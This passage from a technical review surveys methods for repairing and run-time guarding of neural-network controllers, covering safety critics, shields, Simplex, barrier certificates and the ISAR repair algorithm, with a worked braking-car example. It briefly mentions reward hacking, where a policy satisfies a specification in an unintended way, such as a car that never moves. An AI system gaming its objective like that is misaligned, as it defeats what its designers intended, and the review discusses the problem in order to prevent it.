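For this rule, adding the smallest gap so far to the input would solve the problem. Rules with deadlines need more, such as the time since some event. Gómez-Ruiz, Donzé and Dang (2025) present *RLRom*, a tool that can add robustness scores to the policy's input, its reward, or both. They began with formulas that look back only a short way or not at all, because longer ones easily violate the Markov assumption. They also plan to add reward machines, small automata that track progress through a task, and *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) pursues the same combination.

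Another drawback of scoring a whole run is that the score arrives only at the end. *TGPO* (Meng, Chen and Fan, 2025) breaks a specification into subgoals, each with a deadline, and conditions that must hold throughout. One part of the system proposes when to reach each subgoal, and a policy that takes the time as an input learns to meet this schedule, with rewards along the way. The method trains new policies for complicated tasks, but the same kind of feedback would be useful in repair.

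Gómez-Ruiz and colleagues also warn of reward hacking, where a policy satisfies the specification in an unintended way. For example, a car can satisfy "never hit the obstacle" by never moving. STLGym can replace the original reward with robustness, in which case the specification must describe the task as well as the danger. RLRom can instead add a weighted robustness score to the original reward. This keeps the incentive to do the task, but again allows enough reward to compensate for a violation.

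Lyu and colleagues instead use robustness to work out what the policy should have done. Their method finds the part of a run that breaks the specification and searches for replacement actions that start at or before the violation. The search favours high robustness and small changes to the original actions. For the car that coasts at 45 m, it could find that braking half a second earlier prevents the crash. The method then reruns the system with the replacement, repeats the search if another violation appears, and adds the corrected run to the training data. It needs a working simulation but no formula for the losing set. However, the correction applies to one run, and the retrained network may not reproduce it. Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that simple retraining sometimes gives a less robust controller, because the network's structure may not suit the new data.

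### Repairing the policy together with a safety critic

Boetius and Leue (2024), in *Counterexample-Guided Repair of Reinforcement Learning Systems Using Safety Critics*, start from a general loop in which a search finds starting states from which the policy fails, retraining removes those failures, and the search begins again. Retraining should produce the policy with the highest expected reward among those that are safe from every starting state the search has found.

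Ordinary gradient methods have difficulty with that problem. Checking whether a policy is safe from a given state takes a whole simulated run. Each action also affects all later ones, so the estimated effect of a small change in the weights can become very large over a long run.

Boetius and Leue therefore train a second model, called a safety critic, to predict the outcome. The critic estimates

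V(s) = min c(s_t), for t = 0, …, T

where s is the starting state, s_t is the state after t steps under the current policy, and c is a margin that is negative exactly when a state is unsafe. V is thus the worst margin in the next T steps. For the car, c can be the distance to the obstacle. If the simulation lets the car continue past the obstacle, the policy that coasts at 45 m and then brakes fully stops 5 m beyond it, so V is −5. A policy that brakes at once stops 5 m short, and V is 5. A negative value means that the state is outside this policy's feasible set, though not necessarily in the losing set.

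The critic can be wrong too. If it gives the coasting policy a value of 1 at 45 m, the safety constraint appears to be met and retraining has no reason to change anything. The method therefore repairs both models in turn:

1. Retrain the critic until it gives a negative value to every listed starting state from which the current policy fails.
2. Retrain the policy to earn a high reward, on condition that the critic gives no listed state a negative value.
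3. Simulate the new policy from the listed states, and return to step 1 if any run fails.

Repeating these steps can bring back an earlier failure. Suppose the first round replaces coasting with a swerve into a barrier. In the second round, the critic learns that swerving is unsafe, but its training data no longer contains the coasting failures. It may then rate coasting as safe again, and the policy can return to coasting. Boetius and Leue propose preventing this by keeping earlier unsafe runs in the critic's training data.

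The method can work with any specification whose violations a tool can find, and without such a tool it can use failures that engineers happen to observe. The version in the paper assumes that the same action in the same state always has the same result, and that failures during training are harmless because they happen in simulation. *Shielded Reinforcement Learning Under Dynamic Temporal Logic Constraints* (2026) addresses training on real robots, where a violation can interrupt learning and require human help, and proposes enforcing the specification during training as well. The 2024 paper contains no experiments, so it gives reasons to expect that a critic would help but doesn't measure how much.

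### Learning from fuzzed demonstrations

Tappler and colleagues measured the effect of repair. Their method first searches for one successful run, such as a way through a level of Super Mario Bros. The search tries actions until Mario loses a life, then backs up and tries something else. The points it backs up to are useful for testing because some continuations from them fail and at least one succeeds. Each test replays the successful run up to one of these points, then lets the policy take over for a limited number of steps. At each step, the test has a 1 per cent chance of substituting a random action, to check whether the policy can recover from small disturbances.

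The successful run is also the starting point for fuzzing, which here means making many varied copies of it. A genetic algorithm inserts, removes and replaces actions and joins parts of different runs. It favours runs that earn a high reward and reach new states. In the Mario experiments it simulated 5,000 runs per level, and the successful ones became demonstrations.

When the policy fails a test, the method collects the parts of these demonstrations that lie near the failure. The network then trains on a mixture of demonstrations and its own past behaviour. The share of demonstrations rises gradually from zero to a half, so training doesn't change the policy too abruptly. The network then goes through another 5,000 runs of ordinary training, still with demonstrations mixed in, before the tests start again.

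The researchers compared two rounds of repair with training the original policy for longer. They repeated each five times and gave both the same number of simulated runs, including those used for fuzzing. On level 4, where the original policy already earned a high reward, longer training could make it less safe. The first round of repair also lowered overall safety because, although it fixed most of the failed tests, it caused failures elsewhere. The second round fixed most of these new failures, leaving one test that still failed in three of the five repetitions.

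On level 3, longer training improved neither reward nor safety. After the first repair, the policy passed nearly all the tests, but it earned little reward because it kept failing at a point that no test covered. Tappler and colleagues noticed this from the length of the runs, added demonstrations from near that point, and trained more heavily on them. The second repair raised the reward and kept the test failure rate low.

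The method also helped in a simpler navigation task with three rooms and patches of lava. Repair reduced the share of failed tests to 0.62 per cent, and the policy reached its goal in fewer steps. The size of the improvement is unclear because the paper's text gives the original share as 16 per cent, but its chart only goes up to about 3 per cent. The 16 may be a misprint for 1.6.

These results support the claim that fine-tuning can improve safety and performance together, and that the choice of training data matters more than additional training. But they come from computer games, and all the tests start from points along a single successful run.

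### Whether the loop has to end

The level 3 policy illustrates the main objection to retraining. Other failures may remain after every known one is corrected, and each correction can cause new ones. An engineer who keeps retraining therefore has no general guarantee of ever finishing.

Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2023), in *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks*, studied this question for models considered on their own, without a machine attached. The requirement says which outputs are acceptable for every input in some set. Such a set usually contains infinitely many inputs, but each round of repair deals only with the finite list of counterexamples found so far. They proved that if the loop ends, the repaired model meets the whole requirement and is the best such model, at least compared with similar ones. Whether it must end depends on the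 model, the inputs and the verifier:

| Model | Inputs | Counterexample supplied each round | Must the loop end? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression, linear support vector machine, or network with only linear layers | Bounded, with flat sides | The worst one | Yes |
| Linear classifier or single ReLU neuron | A box | The worst one, at a corner of the box | Yes |
| Neural network | Bounded | The worst one | Unknown |
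| Neural network | Unbounded | The worst one | No |
| Any model | Even if bounded | Any one | No |

The two positive results also assume that the requirement on the outputs is linear. A worst violation can then always be found at a corner of the input set, and since there are finitely many corners, the loop eventually runs out of them. This argument fails for a neural network, where the worst violation can be anywhere inside the set and can move whenever the weights change. The unknown case arises in ordinary controllers, whose inputs are normally bounded because their sensors have limited ranges.

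A small example from the paper shows why the choice of counterexample matters. A model has one adjustable number, θ, and outputs θ − x for any input x between 0 and 1. The output must never be negative, and θ should stay as close to zero as possible, so the right answer is θ = 1. A verifier that looks for the worst violation reports x = 1, and one repair is enough. A verifier that stops at the first violation it finds might report 1/6, then 1/4, then 3/10, and so on, approaching 1/2. Each repair raises θ just enough to fix the latest violation, so θ stays below 1/2 and never reaches 1.

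Boetius and colleagues repaired image classifiers, aircraft control networks and other models, and found no practical drawback to using a verifier that stops early instead of finding the worst violation. For the image and aircraft networks, stopping early usually made repair faster. Finding the worst violation often meant fewer rounds, but each round took longer. The lack of a termination theorem is therefore not evidence that repair usually runs forever.

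Their experiments also show that testing can miss violations. To speed up repair of the image classifier, they first used a fast search that can find violations but cannot prove that there are none. When that search found nothing more, they switched to a verifier, which often found further violations that needed several more rounds of repair.

Even the positive results do not automatically apply to closed-loop controllers, because whether a starting state is safe depends on the dynamics and on many successive decisions. The theorems also assume that every round removes all the listed counterexamples, whereas fine-tuning may leave some in place. Cascioli and colleagues could prove that their decision-tree method terminates because they assumed a finite number of states and a repair step that always succeeds. Fine-tuning a controller for a machine with continuous position and speed satisfies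 neither assumption.

### When verification fails again

Supporters of retraining can reply that only the final controller matters. If a sound verifier proves that a retrained network is safe, the proof is as good as one for an edited controller. In the cruise-control comparison, for example, fine-tuned controllers of both types passed verification, although the researchers had supplied the losing set and the correct action.

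This addresses the worry that undiscovered failures remain, at least within the model the verifier uses, but not the worry about termination. Kresse and colleagues point out that fine-tuning methods generally get a guarantee only after fine-tuning, if at all, and cannot ensure progress towards it.

If verification fails because of a real counterexample, an engineer can add it to the training data, along with all the earlier ones, and retrain the network so that it is less likely to repeat an old mistake. But retraining changes weights throughout the network, so the proof has to start over. After a ReachECO patch, by contrast, the analysis can resume from the first step that the patch could affect.

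A failed proof may also be a false alarm, and retraining on it could replace good behaviour for no benefit. Simulating the controller from the suspect states first, as in ReachECO, can show whether the danger is real.

Since no theorem limits the number of rounds, a project has to set its own limit. A team that reaches the limit may have a controller that is much safer than the original but has no certificate. If the verifier proved some starting states safe, the team can restrict the machine to starting from those. The team can also try a local edit, if the controller's structure allows one, or leave the network unchanged and add a separate component that overrides dangerous actions during operation.

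## The case for guarding the policy while it runs

A project that has used up its repair rounds can still deploy the network if another component prevents the accidents. Supporters of run-time guarding argue that nobody needs to trust the learned policy at all, as long as a simpler component checks each action and can override it. Engineers then verify that component instead of the network. Because the guard checks only the proposed action, a network with ten million weights is no harder to guard than one with a hundred. Aviation standards already include this arrangement under the name run-time assurance.

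### The Simplex pattern

The best-known form is the Simplex architecture, which predates deep learning. A performance controller, here the neural network, runs the machine most of the time. The backup is a safety controller that is usually slower or more cautious, but simple enough to verify. A switching rule selects which controller acts at each step.

Engineers have to find the safety controller's feasible set, the states from which that controller keeps the machine safe forever. They also have to show that the switching rule transfers control to it before any action by the network can take the machine out of that set.

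The car from the earlier example is travelling at 20 m/s and can stop in 40 m. Its safety controller here always brakes fully. When the car is 52 m from the obstacle, the network outputs "coast". Coasting for half a second would leave 42 m, which is enough to stop, so the rule allows it. At 42 m the network outputs "coast" again. That would leave 32 m, which is too short, so the rule switches to the safety controller and the car stops 2 m before the obstacle.

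The guard approves an action only if the safety controller could still keep the machine safe afterwards. The safety controller's own action is therefore acceptable at the next decision, and it leads to another state from which the controller can keep the machine safe. If the machine starts in such a state, it will always have an acceptable action while it runs. This argument requires a backup action in every state that the guard allows, which a filter that rejects only actions leading straight to a collision does not ensure.

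A car's backup is often to stop. An aircraft cannot stop in the air, so it needs something like a holding pattern, with enough fuel and clear airspace to fly it. It is hard to say what the backup would be for a powered prosthesis mid-stride.

A cautious backup also reduces performance. If the safety controller brakes at only 2.5 m/s², the car needs 80 m to stop from 20 m/s, so the rule has to intervene before the gap falls below 80 m. The network then never drives at 20 m/s with a gap of 40 to 80 m, although a car using full brakes could still stop in that distance.

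### Shields and predictive filters

Shielding applies the same idea to reinforcement learning, but computes the override from a model and a specification. The classical method uses a model with finitely many states. An algorithm starts with the set of unsafe states and repeatedly adds any state where every available action might lead into the set, until there are none left to add. The result is called the losing set, and the shield blocks any action that might lead into it. Every state outside the losing set has at least one permitted action, so the construction guarantees a backup there.

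Only the model remains to be verified, and it must include everything the real machine might do. Goodall and Belardinelli (2026) note in *RECREG* that designers usually build it from a pessimistic view of the environment. In their judgement, this limits classical shields to known environments or simple safety rules.

A predictive safety filter plans at each step instead of computing the set in advance. In Zhou and colleagues' version, an optimiser takes the network's proposed action and searches for later actions that keep the modelled machine safe for the next T steps. If it finds some, the machine carries out the proposed action. If not, a second search looks for a different first action.

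A filter can fail if it plans too few steps ahead. One that plans six half-second steps ahead would let the car coast at 45 m, because the crash comes only in the seventh step, and by the next decision no plan can prevent it.

Designers can avoid this by requiring every plan to end in a state, such as a standstill, from which a known controller can keep the machine safe indefinitely. If the next search fails or runs out of time, the machine can then finish the last approved plan. Engineers have to verify that the controller can keep the machine safe from those final states, and that the model's errors are too small to make the plan unsafe.

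Zhou and colleagues' formulation has no such end condition, and they accept that the search may find no safe action, in which case the model predicts that a violation is inevitable. They point out that this warning comes up to T steps ahead, which may leave time for more drastic measures, and that their solver still returns the least bad plan it can find.

### Learning the backup

Many machines come without a verified safety controller. RECREG, Goodall and Belardinelli's method, trains a backup policy alongside the task policy. The task policy learns to earn reward, while the backup policy learns only to make a safety violation as unlikely as possible. At each step, a shield estimates the risk of a violation if the machine takes the task policy's action and then follows the backup policy. If the risk is below a threshold, the shield allows the action. Otherwise, the backup policy acts.

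The thresholds work as a risk budget. A user who accepts a 5 per cent chance of a violation over 100 steps could allow 0.05 per cent at each step. Goodall and Belardinelli consider this equal division too cautious in most cases. They describe an alternative that deducts only the immediate risk of each step and carries the rest of the budget forward.

The shielded policy provably stays within the overall limit, whatever the task policy does, if the thresholds add up to no more than that limit and the backup policy is already safe enough from every starting state. The second condition is a probabilistic version of the earlier requirement for a backup action.

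How soon the guarantee applies depends on what the engineer knows. If the engineer knows the probability of every transition between states, the guarantee holds from the first step of training. If the method estimates those probabilities from experience, the guarantee holds with high probability once the learner has tried every action in every state often enough. A third version learns the risk directly, without a model, and its guarantee holds only after learning has converged. These results are for systems with a manageable number of states, in which the danger of an action becomes apparent within a fixed number of steps.

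Goodall and Belardinelli compared the version with known probabilities to ProbShield, an earlier shield that needs the same knowledge:

| Environment | Required probability of safety | RECREG: safety | RECREG: return | ProbShield: safety | ProbShield: return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Media streaming | 0.96 | 0.951 | −21.4 | 0.990 | −26.0 |
| Bridge crossing | 0.95 | 1.000 | 1.00 | 0.978 | 0.93 |
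| Colour bomb | 0.99 | 0.997 | 26.3 | 0.985 | 19.0 |
| Mini Pacman | 0.99 | 0.997 | 0.995 | 0.993 | 0.966 |

RECREG earned more in all four. Each method fell slightly short of the required safety once, by no more than the reported uncertainty, so these shortfalls may be sampling error.

The researchers also built a version for the Atari game Seaquest, in which a submarine rescues divers. One rule required the submarine to surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver. The shield predicted violations with a learned model of the game. The shielded agent earned more reward than the alternatives and had a low violation rate, but the guarantee in this version holds only if the learned model is accurate enough.

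### A guard without a proof

*ADReFT* (Cheng, Xie and colleagues, 2025) does without the guarantee. It adds a module to an existing driving system. One part of the module scores the combined danger of the current situation and the system's decision, and another picks one of ten throttle or brake settings. The module overrides the driving system only if the score is high and its own setting is more cautious.

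They trained the module on recorded test runs. They first labelled a moment as dangerous if it came within 3 seconds of a collision or if an obstacle was less than 1 m away, and taught the module to brake as hard as possible at every such moment. They then used reinforcement learning to reward milder corrections that still prevented the crash.

The tests used CARLA, an urban driving simulator, and two driving systems, Roach and Pylot. Each system was tested on 200 runs that had ended in a collision and 200 that had been safe. The module prevented 90.5 per cent of Roach's collisions but caused new ones in 5.5 per cent of the safe runs. For Pylot the figures were 78.5 and 2.5 per cent. Cheng and colleagues report improvements of 85 and 76 per cent, which are the differences between these rates. A simpler guard, which acted on the estimated time to collision, prevented only 58 per cent of Roach's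 collisions and 42 per cent of Pylot's, but it also caused fewer new ones.

Subtracting one rate from the other makes sense only if collisions and safe runs are equally common, as they were in this test. At the measured rates, the module would reduce total crashes only if the unguarded system crashed in more than about 6 per cent of runs for Roach, or about 3 per cent for Pylot. The safe runs came from difficult situations such as junctions and motorway merges, so the module may cause fewer crashes in ordinary traffic. But a driving system fit for public roads would crash far less often than either threshold, and the rate of new crashes would then matter much more than the rate of prevented ones.

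The new collisions also show that slowing down is not always a safe backup action. The module can only make the car brake harder or accelerate less, and it still caused crashes in runs that had been safe.

About half of the module's alarms were for moments the researchers had not labelled dangerous, and it missed about a fifth of the moments they had labelled dangerous. It added only 3.4 milliseconds per frame, compared with 25 for Roach and 89 for Pylot. All the tests assumed perfect perception. Because the override is an unverified neural network, the main argument for having a guard does not apply to this module, and the evidence for the module is of the same kind as the evidence for a retrained policy.

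### What a guard costs

Critics object that a guard leaves the faulty policy in place, so the guard has to intervene every time the fault recurs. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a car whose policy takes a corner slightly wrong. The guard keeps the car in its lane, but control switches back and forth between the policy and the guard, and the car weaves around the bend.

Each intervention can also reduce performance. Zhou and colleagues prove an upper limit on the loss that grows with the square of the run's length when three or more interventions are likely. The limit is loose, however. They scale the cost of each step to between 0 and 1, so a run of 100 steps can lose about 100 at most. If a tenth of the runs contain three or more interventions and the rest contain none, their formula gives a limit of about 515. The theorem explains why repeated interventions are a concern, but it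 does not show that actual losses grow that fast.

Guarding the policy requires computation at every step. The filter of Zhou and colleagues first simulates the network for T steps. If the simulated run becomes unsafe, the filter searches for a safe continuation, and if there is none, it searches again for a replacement action. The calculation therefore takes longest when the machine is closest to danger and has the least time to spare.

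The most serious objection is that a guard's protection depends on the accuracy of its model. Suppose the road is wet and the car can brake at only 4 m/s², while the guard's model uses 5. At 52 m from the obstacle, the guard allows the network to coast because it calculates a stopping distance of 40 m, when the true distance is 50 m. At 42 m the guard brakes as hard as the car can, but the car still hits the obstacle at 8 m/s. A more pessimistic model would have prevented the collision, but it would also make the car brake earlier on every dry day.

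### Using the interventions to repair the policy

An override shows where the network was wrong and supplies a safe alternative, so it can serve as training data. RECREG does something similar during training by giving every blocked action a value of zero. Otherwise the task policy might keep proposing actions with a high expected reward that the shield will always reject.

Zhou and colleagues apply the idea to a finished network. In what they call naive repair, they run the network with its guard, record the actions the machine actually took, and fine-tune the network on them. They repeat this until the guard no longer intervenes in a batch of runs. This gives some confidence that the network is safe but does not prove it.

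Naive repair makes the network slower or clumsier than it needs to be, because the network copies a guard that chooses its actions for safety alone. The minimally deviating version therefore edits the safe runs before the network learns from them. For each run, an optimiser looks for small changes that bring the actions closer to what the original network would have done, while keeping the run safe according to the model. The network trains on the edited runs and goes through naive repair again, and the cycle repeats until the difference from the original stops shrinking.

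On the hill-climbing task, naive repair made the network keep to the speed limit but raised the average number of steps it took from 83.8 to 89.3. With minimal deviation, the average was 84.9, which recovered about four-fifths of the lost time, and the guard did not intervene in any of the runs.

In that task the guard had the simulator's own equations of motion. Zhou and colleagues also tried the method on a simulated car that loses traction. There the guard lacked the true dynamics and used a bicycle model instead, which treats the car as if it had one front and one rear wheel. They report that the repair was still effective. But a single car on an empty road is too narrow a test to show how wrong a model can be before the guard starts to approve dangerous actions.

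### Repairing the certificate after a change

A guard may also have to intervene because the surroundings have changed. In *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair*, Lv, Wang and colleagues (2026) consider a machine that engineers have proved safe but that later meets a new, permanent obstacle. Their examples are mining and inspection robots, which work in places that rarely change. A shield would have to steer such a robot around the obstacle on every trip. The researchers propose repairing the policy and its proof once instead.

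The proof takes the form of a barrier certificate. This is a function B that gives each state a number and meets three conditions:

- B(x) ≤ 0 for every starting state x.
- B(x) > 0 for every unsafe state x.
- B(f(x, π(x))) ≤ λB(x) for every state x outside the unsafe set, where λ is a constant between 0 and 1.

A run starts in a state whose value is zero or below. By the third condition, the next state's value is at most λ times that value, so it is also zero or below. The same holds at every later step, and since all unsafe states have positive values, the run never reaches one.

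For a car that always brakes fully, B = v²/10 − d + 1 works as a certificate, where v is the speed and d the distance to the obstacle. At 45 m and 20 m/s, B is −4 and stays there until the car stops. If the policy coasts for half a second instead, B rises to 6. This breaks the third condition, so B is not a certificate for that policy.

Lv and colleagues use a neural network for B and check the conditions on a grid of states. They tighten each condition by a margin that allows for how much the functions can change between grid points. The certificate covers the states at the decision steps but not the motion between them.

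When a new obstacle appears, the method draws a box around it. The old policy and certificate stay in force outside the box, while a local certificate and, if necessary, a local policy apply inside. The two certificates must also fit together where runs cross the edge of the box. For each direction of crossing, the highest possible certificate value just after the edge must be no more than λ times the lowest possible value just before it. The method uses reachability analysis to find the possible crossings, and it can rescale the local certificate to help it meet this condition.

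The local certificate comes from up to three stages, each of which changes more than the last:

1. Reuse a policy and certificate from an earlier region, and recalculate only the last layer of the certificate. This is a linear program, which a solver can handle quickly.
2. If no last layer meets the conditions, adjust the policy as well, using the remaining violation as the training signal.
3. If that takes too long, train a new policy and certificate for the box alone.

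The researchers tested this on four small control problems, adding five obstacles to each, one at a time. The method produced a certificate in all 20 cases. Retraining the whole policy and certificate succeeded in only three cases, all for the first obstacle. It did not succeed within two hours in the other 17.

| Problem | First repair | Each later repair | Full retraining, first obstacle | Repairs for three obstacles | Shield, 200 runs with three obstacles |
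|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | 68 s | 14–15 s | 1,516 s | 96 s | 573 s |
| B2 | 50 s | 11–54 s | 1,310 s | 115 s | 159 s |
| Mountain Car | 322 s | 28–29 s | 1,114 s | 379 s | 1,010 s |
| Pendulum | 932 s | 83–86 s | Failed | 1,102 s | 1,841 s |

Lv and colleagues say that their method is on average 17.3 times faster than retraining, but this average covers only the three cases where retraining worked, and the individual speedups range from 3.5 to 26 times. After five obstacles, the repaired policies earned on average 16.2 per cent less reward than the originals. On the third obstacle, scaling the box to 60 per cent of its usual size made repair impossible on all four problems, and scaling it to 140 per cent forced the method into its slower stages.

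Whether repair or the shield takes less time depends on how often the machine meets the obstacles. On B1 with three obstacles, the repairs took 95.7 seconds in total, and the shield's checks and interventions took 573.2 seconds over 200 runs. If the shield's time builds up evenly, repair takes less time overall after about 33 runs on B1 and about 146 on B2. For an obstacle that disappears after ten runs, the shield would be the better choice. Lv and colleagues accept this and claim an advantage for lasting changes, not "uniform superiority".

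### Why did the shield fail at all?

On B1 with three obstacles, the repaired policy succeeded in every run, while the shielded policy failed in six of 200 (3 per cent). The shielded policy also failed twice on B2 with three obstacles, but it never failed in the other ten comparisons. The failures are odd because the shield was a 2024 method that its developers describe as provably safe.

Lv and colleagues don't explain the failures or define a successful run. The six failed runs may have ended in collisions, perhaps because the shield's planner didn't find a safe action in time or because the machine was already too close to the obstacle when the shield began to account for it. The machine may also have avoided collisions but not reached its goal, if the shield kept turning it away.

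The rewards do not show whether the six failed runs were collisions. The researchers subtract 50 points for a collision, so six collisions in 200 runs would lower the average by 1.5 points. The shield's average fell by 2.7 points when the third obstacle was added, but it had already fallen by 2.2 points with the second, when no run failed. Until somebody examines the failed runs, the 97 per cent figure is weak evidence that repair is safer than shielding, though the difference in computing time is better supported.

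### Whether guard and repair are rivals

The first repairs took between 50 and 932 seconds, and Lv and colleagues do not say what protects the machine in the meantime. The old certificate does not cover the new obstacle, and the old policy may steer into it. An inspection robot could stop and wait, but a car at 20 m/s would travel a kilometre during the shortest of these repairs, and an aircraft cannot stop in flight. Unless the machine can stop or keep away from the obstacle, it needs a guard until the repair is finished.

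Repair, in turn, reduces the number of actions the guard must override. On the pendulum with three obstacles, the shield intervened 5,789 times in 200 runs, or about 29 times per run. RECREG's guarantee and the Simplex argument hold for any policy, so engineers can retrain the network without proving the guard safe again.

Designers have to choose between repairing a policy and guarding it mainly when one of the two is unavailable. A machine with no safe backup action, or too little computing power to check every step, has to rely on a policy that is safe by itself. If the policy's network is too large or irregular to verify, the safety proof has to be based on the guard.

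Repairing a policy and also guarding it does not necessarily give two independent layers of protection. If the certificate and the guard both assume that the car can brake at 5 m/s², neither can be relied on when a wet road reduces braking below that. Lv and colleagues do not analyze errors in perception or in the model, but they suggest enlarging the unsafe set where engineers know how large those errors can be. A guard adds more protection if it uses information that the certificate does not, such as a measurement of how well the brakes are working that day.

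## Does a repair leave safe behaviour intact?

The main objection to retraining is that it can damage behaviour that was already safe. People have tested that behaviour, come to rely on it and perhaps proved it correct, so a new failure there may go unnoticed for a long time. Local edits and guards carry some of the same risk. The size of the risk depends partly on what counts as "intact", which researchers define in several ways.

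### How fixing one case breaks another

A neural network uses the same weights to calculate its action in every state. Suppose one unit in the braking car's network reacts to slow or stationary objects ahead. The unit outputs 1 when the car is 45 m from an obstacle at 20 m/s, and 0.5 in dense traffic with a lorry close behind. The network multiplies this output by a weight of 2 to get the braking command. The car therefore brakes at 2 m/s² for the obstacle until its next decision, half a second later. Even if it then brakes at its full 5 m/s², it hits the obstacle, because it has about 35 m left and needs 36 m to stop. In traffic it brakes at 1 m/s², and the lorry has room to do the same.

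An engineer raises the weight to 2.5. After braking at 2.5 m/s² for half a second, the car is 35.3 m from the obstacle and needs 35.2 m to stop at full braking, so it can just stop in time. But the change also makes the car brake at 1.25 m/s² in traffic. If the lorry can avoid hitting the car only when the car brakes at 1.2 m/s² or less, the repair prevents one collision but causes another.

A real network has thousands of weights, and some other combination of changes might fix the obstacle case without affecting the traffic case. Training is steered toward such a combination only if the training data include traffic. Machine-learning researchers call the loss of old abilities during training on new ones catastrophic forgetting. Lu and colleagues saw it when they retrained the controller of a simulated underwater vehicle by reinforcement learning. All the training runs began from failing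 states, which lay in one corner of the range of starting states. The regions that lost their safety proof were in the opposite corner.

An engineer could avoid the conflict by storing a separate policy for each group of starting states. Lu and colleagues prefer a single policy, because storing many and switching between them takes memory and computing time.

### Three meanings of preservation

In the strictest sense, a repair preserves behaviour in a region if the new policy gives exactly the same action as the old one in every state there. The circuit patches of Kresse and colleagues guarantee this for every cell they leave unchanged. But identical actions in a region guarantee the same outcome only for runs that stay in it. Suppose a repair changes nothing beyond 50 m from the obstacle but makes the car swerve into a barrier at 45 m. A car that starts at 60 m behaves as before for the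 first 10 m, then enters the changed region and crashes.

Preservation can also mean continued verification, where every set of starting states that a sound verifier certified before the repair must still pass afterwards. This allows the policy's actions to change. For example, a repaired policy that brakes gently whenever anything is within 200 m might pass wherever the old policy did, but give different commands almost everywhere and take much longer to complete each trip.

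The loosest meaning of "intact" is that the average score doesn't change. *Repairing Neural Networks by Leaving the Right Past Behind* (2022), which deals with predictive models, not controllers, requires a repair to correct a set of failures and keep a given accuracy on a set of benchmark cases. Accuracy can stay the same while different cases fail. For example, a policy that succeeds from 950 of 1,000 starting states both before and after a repair may now succeed from 40 states where it used to fail and fail from 40 where it used to succeed.

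In software engineering, a regression is a case that worked before a change and fails after it. *NeuRecover* (2022) presents a repair tool for neural networks that aims to suppress regressions. The tool uses the network's training history to choose which weights to change, mainly those that moved a lot in training and affected the data on which the network improved.

### Repair with Preservation

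Lu and colleagues make continued verification part of the problem itself. A policy that succeeds from every starting state may not exist, because starting states compete for the same weights. Their alternative, Repair with Preservation, divides the starting states into regions and asks for a new policy π′ that

- repairs as many failed regions as possible,
- on condition that every region verified under the old policy π is still verified under π′.

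The old policy meets this condition, so the problem always has a solution, although the best solution may repair nothing.

To apply the definition, the method runs a verifier on each region and simulates 100 runs from random starting points in it. A region counts as verified if the verifier passes it, and as failed if any of the 100 runs fails. The remaining regions are unclear, because no run failed but the verifier could not prove them safe. The method neither protects nor repairs the unclear regions.

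Their algorithm, incremental simulated annealing repair (ISAR), takes one failed region at a time, starting with the one whose runs come closest to success. It searches for weights θ that raise the score

E(θ) = average margin in the failed region + λ × average of log(margin) over all protected runs

The margin is a run's signal temporal logic score, and the second term is a log barrier. The logarithm is 1.6 for a margin of 5 and −4.6 for a margin of 0.01, and it falls without limit as the margin approaches zero. The constant λ, which Lu and colleagues set to 1, sets the weight of protection relative to repair. A negative margin has no logarithm, so they substitute a floor such as −1,000.

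The barrier alone could let a repair break a protected run. In the underwater case study, the search began with 141 verified regions, which gave 14,100 protected runs. Making one of these runs fail lowers the average by about 0.07, and a gain of 0.1 m in the failed region would outweigh that. ISAR therefore also rejects any change that makes a protected run fail.

ISAR searches by simulated annealing. Each step adds a small random number to every weight and recalculates the score. ISAR keeps the change if the score rises. It sometimes keeps the change if the score falls, but this becomes less likely as the search goes on. Accepting some lower scores lets the search leave a local optimum, a point where every small change lowers the score. When Lu and colleagues used gradient ascent instead, it found no acceptable change in either case study.

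Once a region's sampled runs all succeed, they join the protected runs. The verifier rechecks all the regions only at the end, because checking a region takes about 6 minutes in one case study and 33 in the other. During the search, a verified region is therefore protected only by its 100 sampled runs. It could still fail verification later, and the final check would detect this but not fix it. Lu and colleagues say that this did not happen in their experiments. If it did, they would sample more runs or raise λ.

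### What the safeguard protected

*Repairing Learning-Enabled Controllers While Preserving What Works* (Lu, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2023) first tested ISAR on two small networks, and their 2025 paper added more comparisons. One network steers an underwater vehicle that must stay between 10 and 50 m from a pipe for 30 seconds. The other drives an under-powered car that must reach the top of a hill within 110 seconds, so a failure there means the car did not arrive in time, not that it had an accident.

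| Task and policy | Verified regions | Unclear regions | Failed regions | Failed regions repaired | Verified regions lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Underwater vehicle, original | 141 | 963 | 896 | – | – |
| ISAR | 173 | 1,661 | 166 | 730 | 0 |
| ISAR without its safeguards | 132 | 1,702 | 166 | 730 | 9 |
| Mountain car, original | 366 | 11 | 523 | – | – |
| ISAR | 469 | 21 | 410 | 123 | 0 |
| ISAR without its safeguards | 485 | 52 | 363 | 189 | 29 |

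ISAR repaired 81.4 per cent of the failed regions for the underwater vehicle and 23.5 per cent for the mountain car. The abstract of the 2025 paper lists the two tasks in the opposite order from their percentages, so a reader could wrongly conclude that the mountain car had the higher repair rate.

The guarantee that repair preserves verified regions held in both tasks. For the underwater vehicle, however, it covered only 7 per cent of the starting regions. Most of the improvement there is also unproven. After the repair, samples from 730 previously failed regions no longer produced failures, but the number of verified regions rose by only 32.

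On the mountain car, ISAR repaired 123 of 523 failed regions, which should have left 400, but 410 failed afterwards. No verified region lost its proof, so the ten extra failures must come from the 11 unclear regions, where the old policy had succeeded in all 100 runs. Lu and colleagues write that ISAR preserved all the correct sampled starting states, but they apparently based this on a smaller sample of 10 per region, which could have missed these failures. The underwater-vehicle results show no such loss, although nearly half of the regions were unclear.

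Removing the safeguards had different effects in the two tasks. For the underwater vehicle, nine regions could no longer be proved safe, but no region that had been free of failures before the repair produced one afterwards. On the hill, 29 regions newly failed. At most 11 of those could have been unclear before the repair, so at least 18 had been verified as safe.

Yet the mountain-car policy repaired without safeguards ended with more verified regions in total, 485 against 469, and with fewer failures. Whether it is the worse repair depends on why preservation matters. A manufacturer whose operating rules rely on particular starting states cannot trade them for others, but someone who wants the fewest failures overall might accept the trade. Lu and colleagues treat any loss as unacceptable, but they let users choose what to protect, such as the living room where a care robot usually works.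 The safeguards also raised the repair time from 27 to 1,560 seconds for the underwater vehicle and from 15 to 360 seconds for the car.

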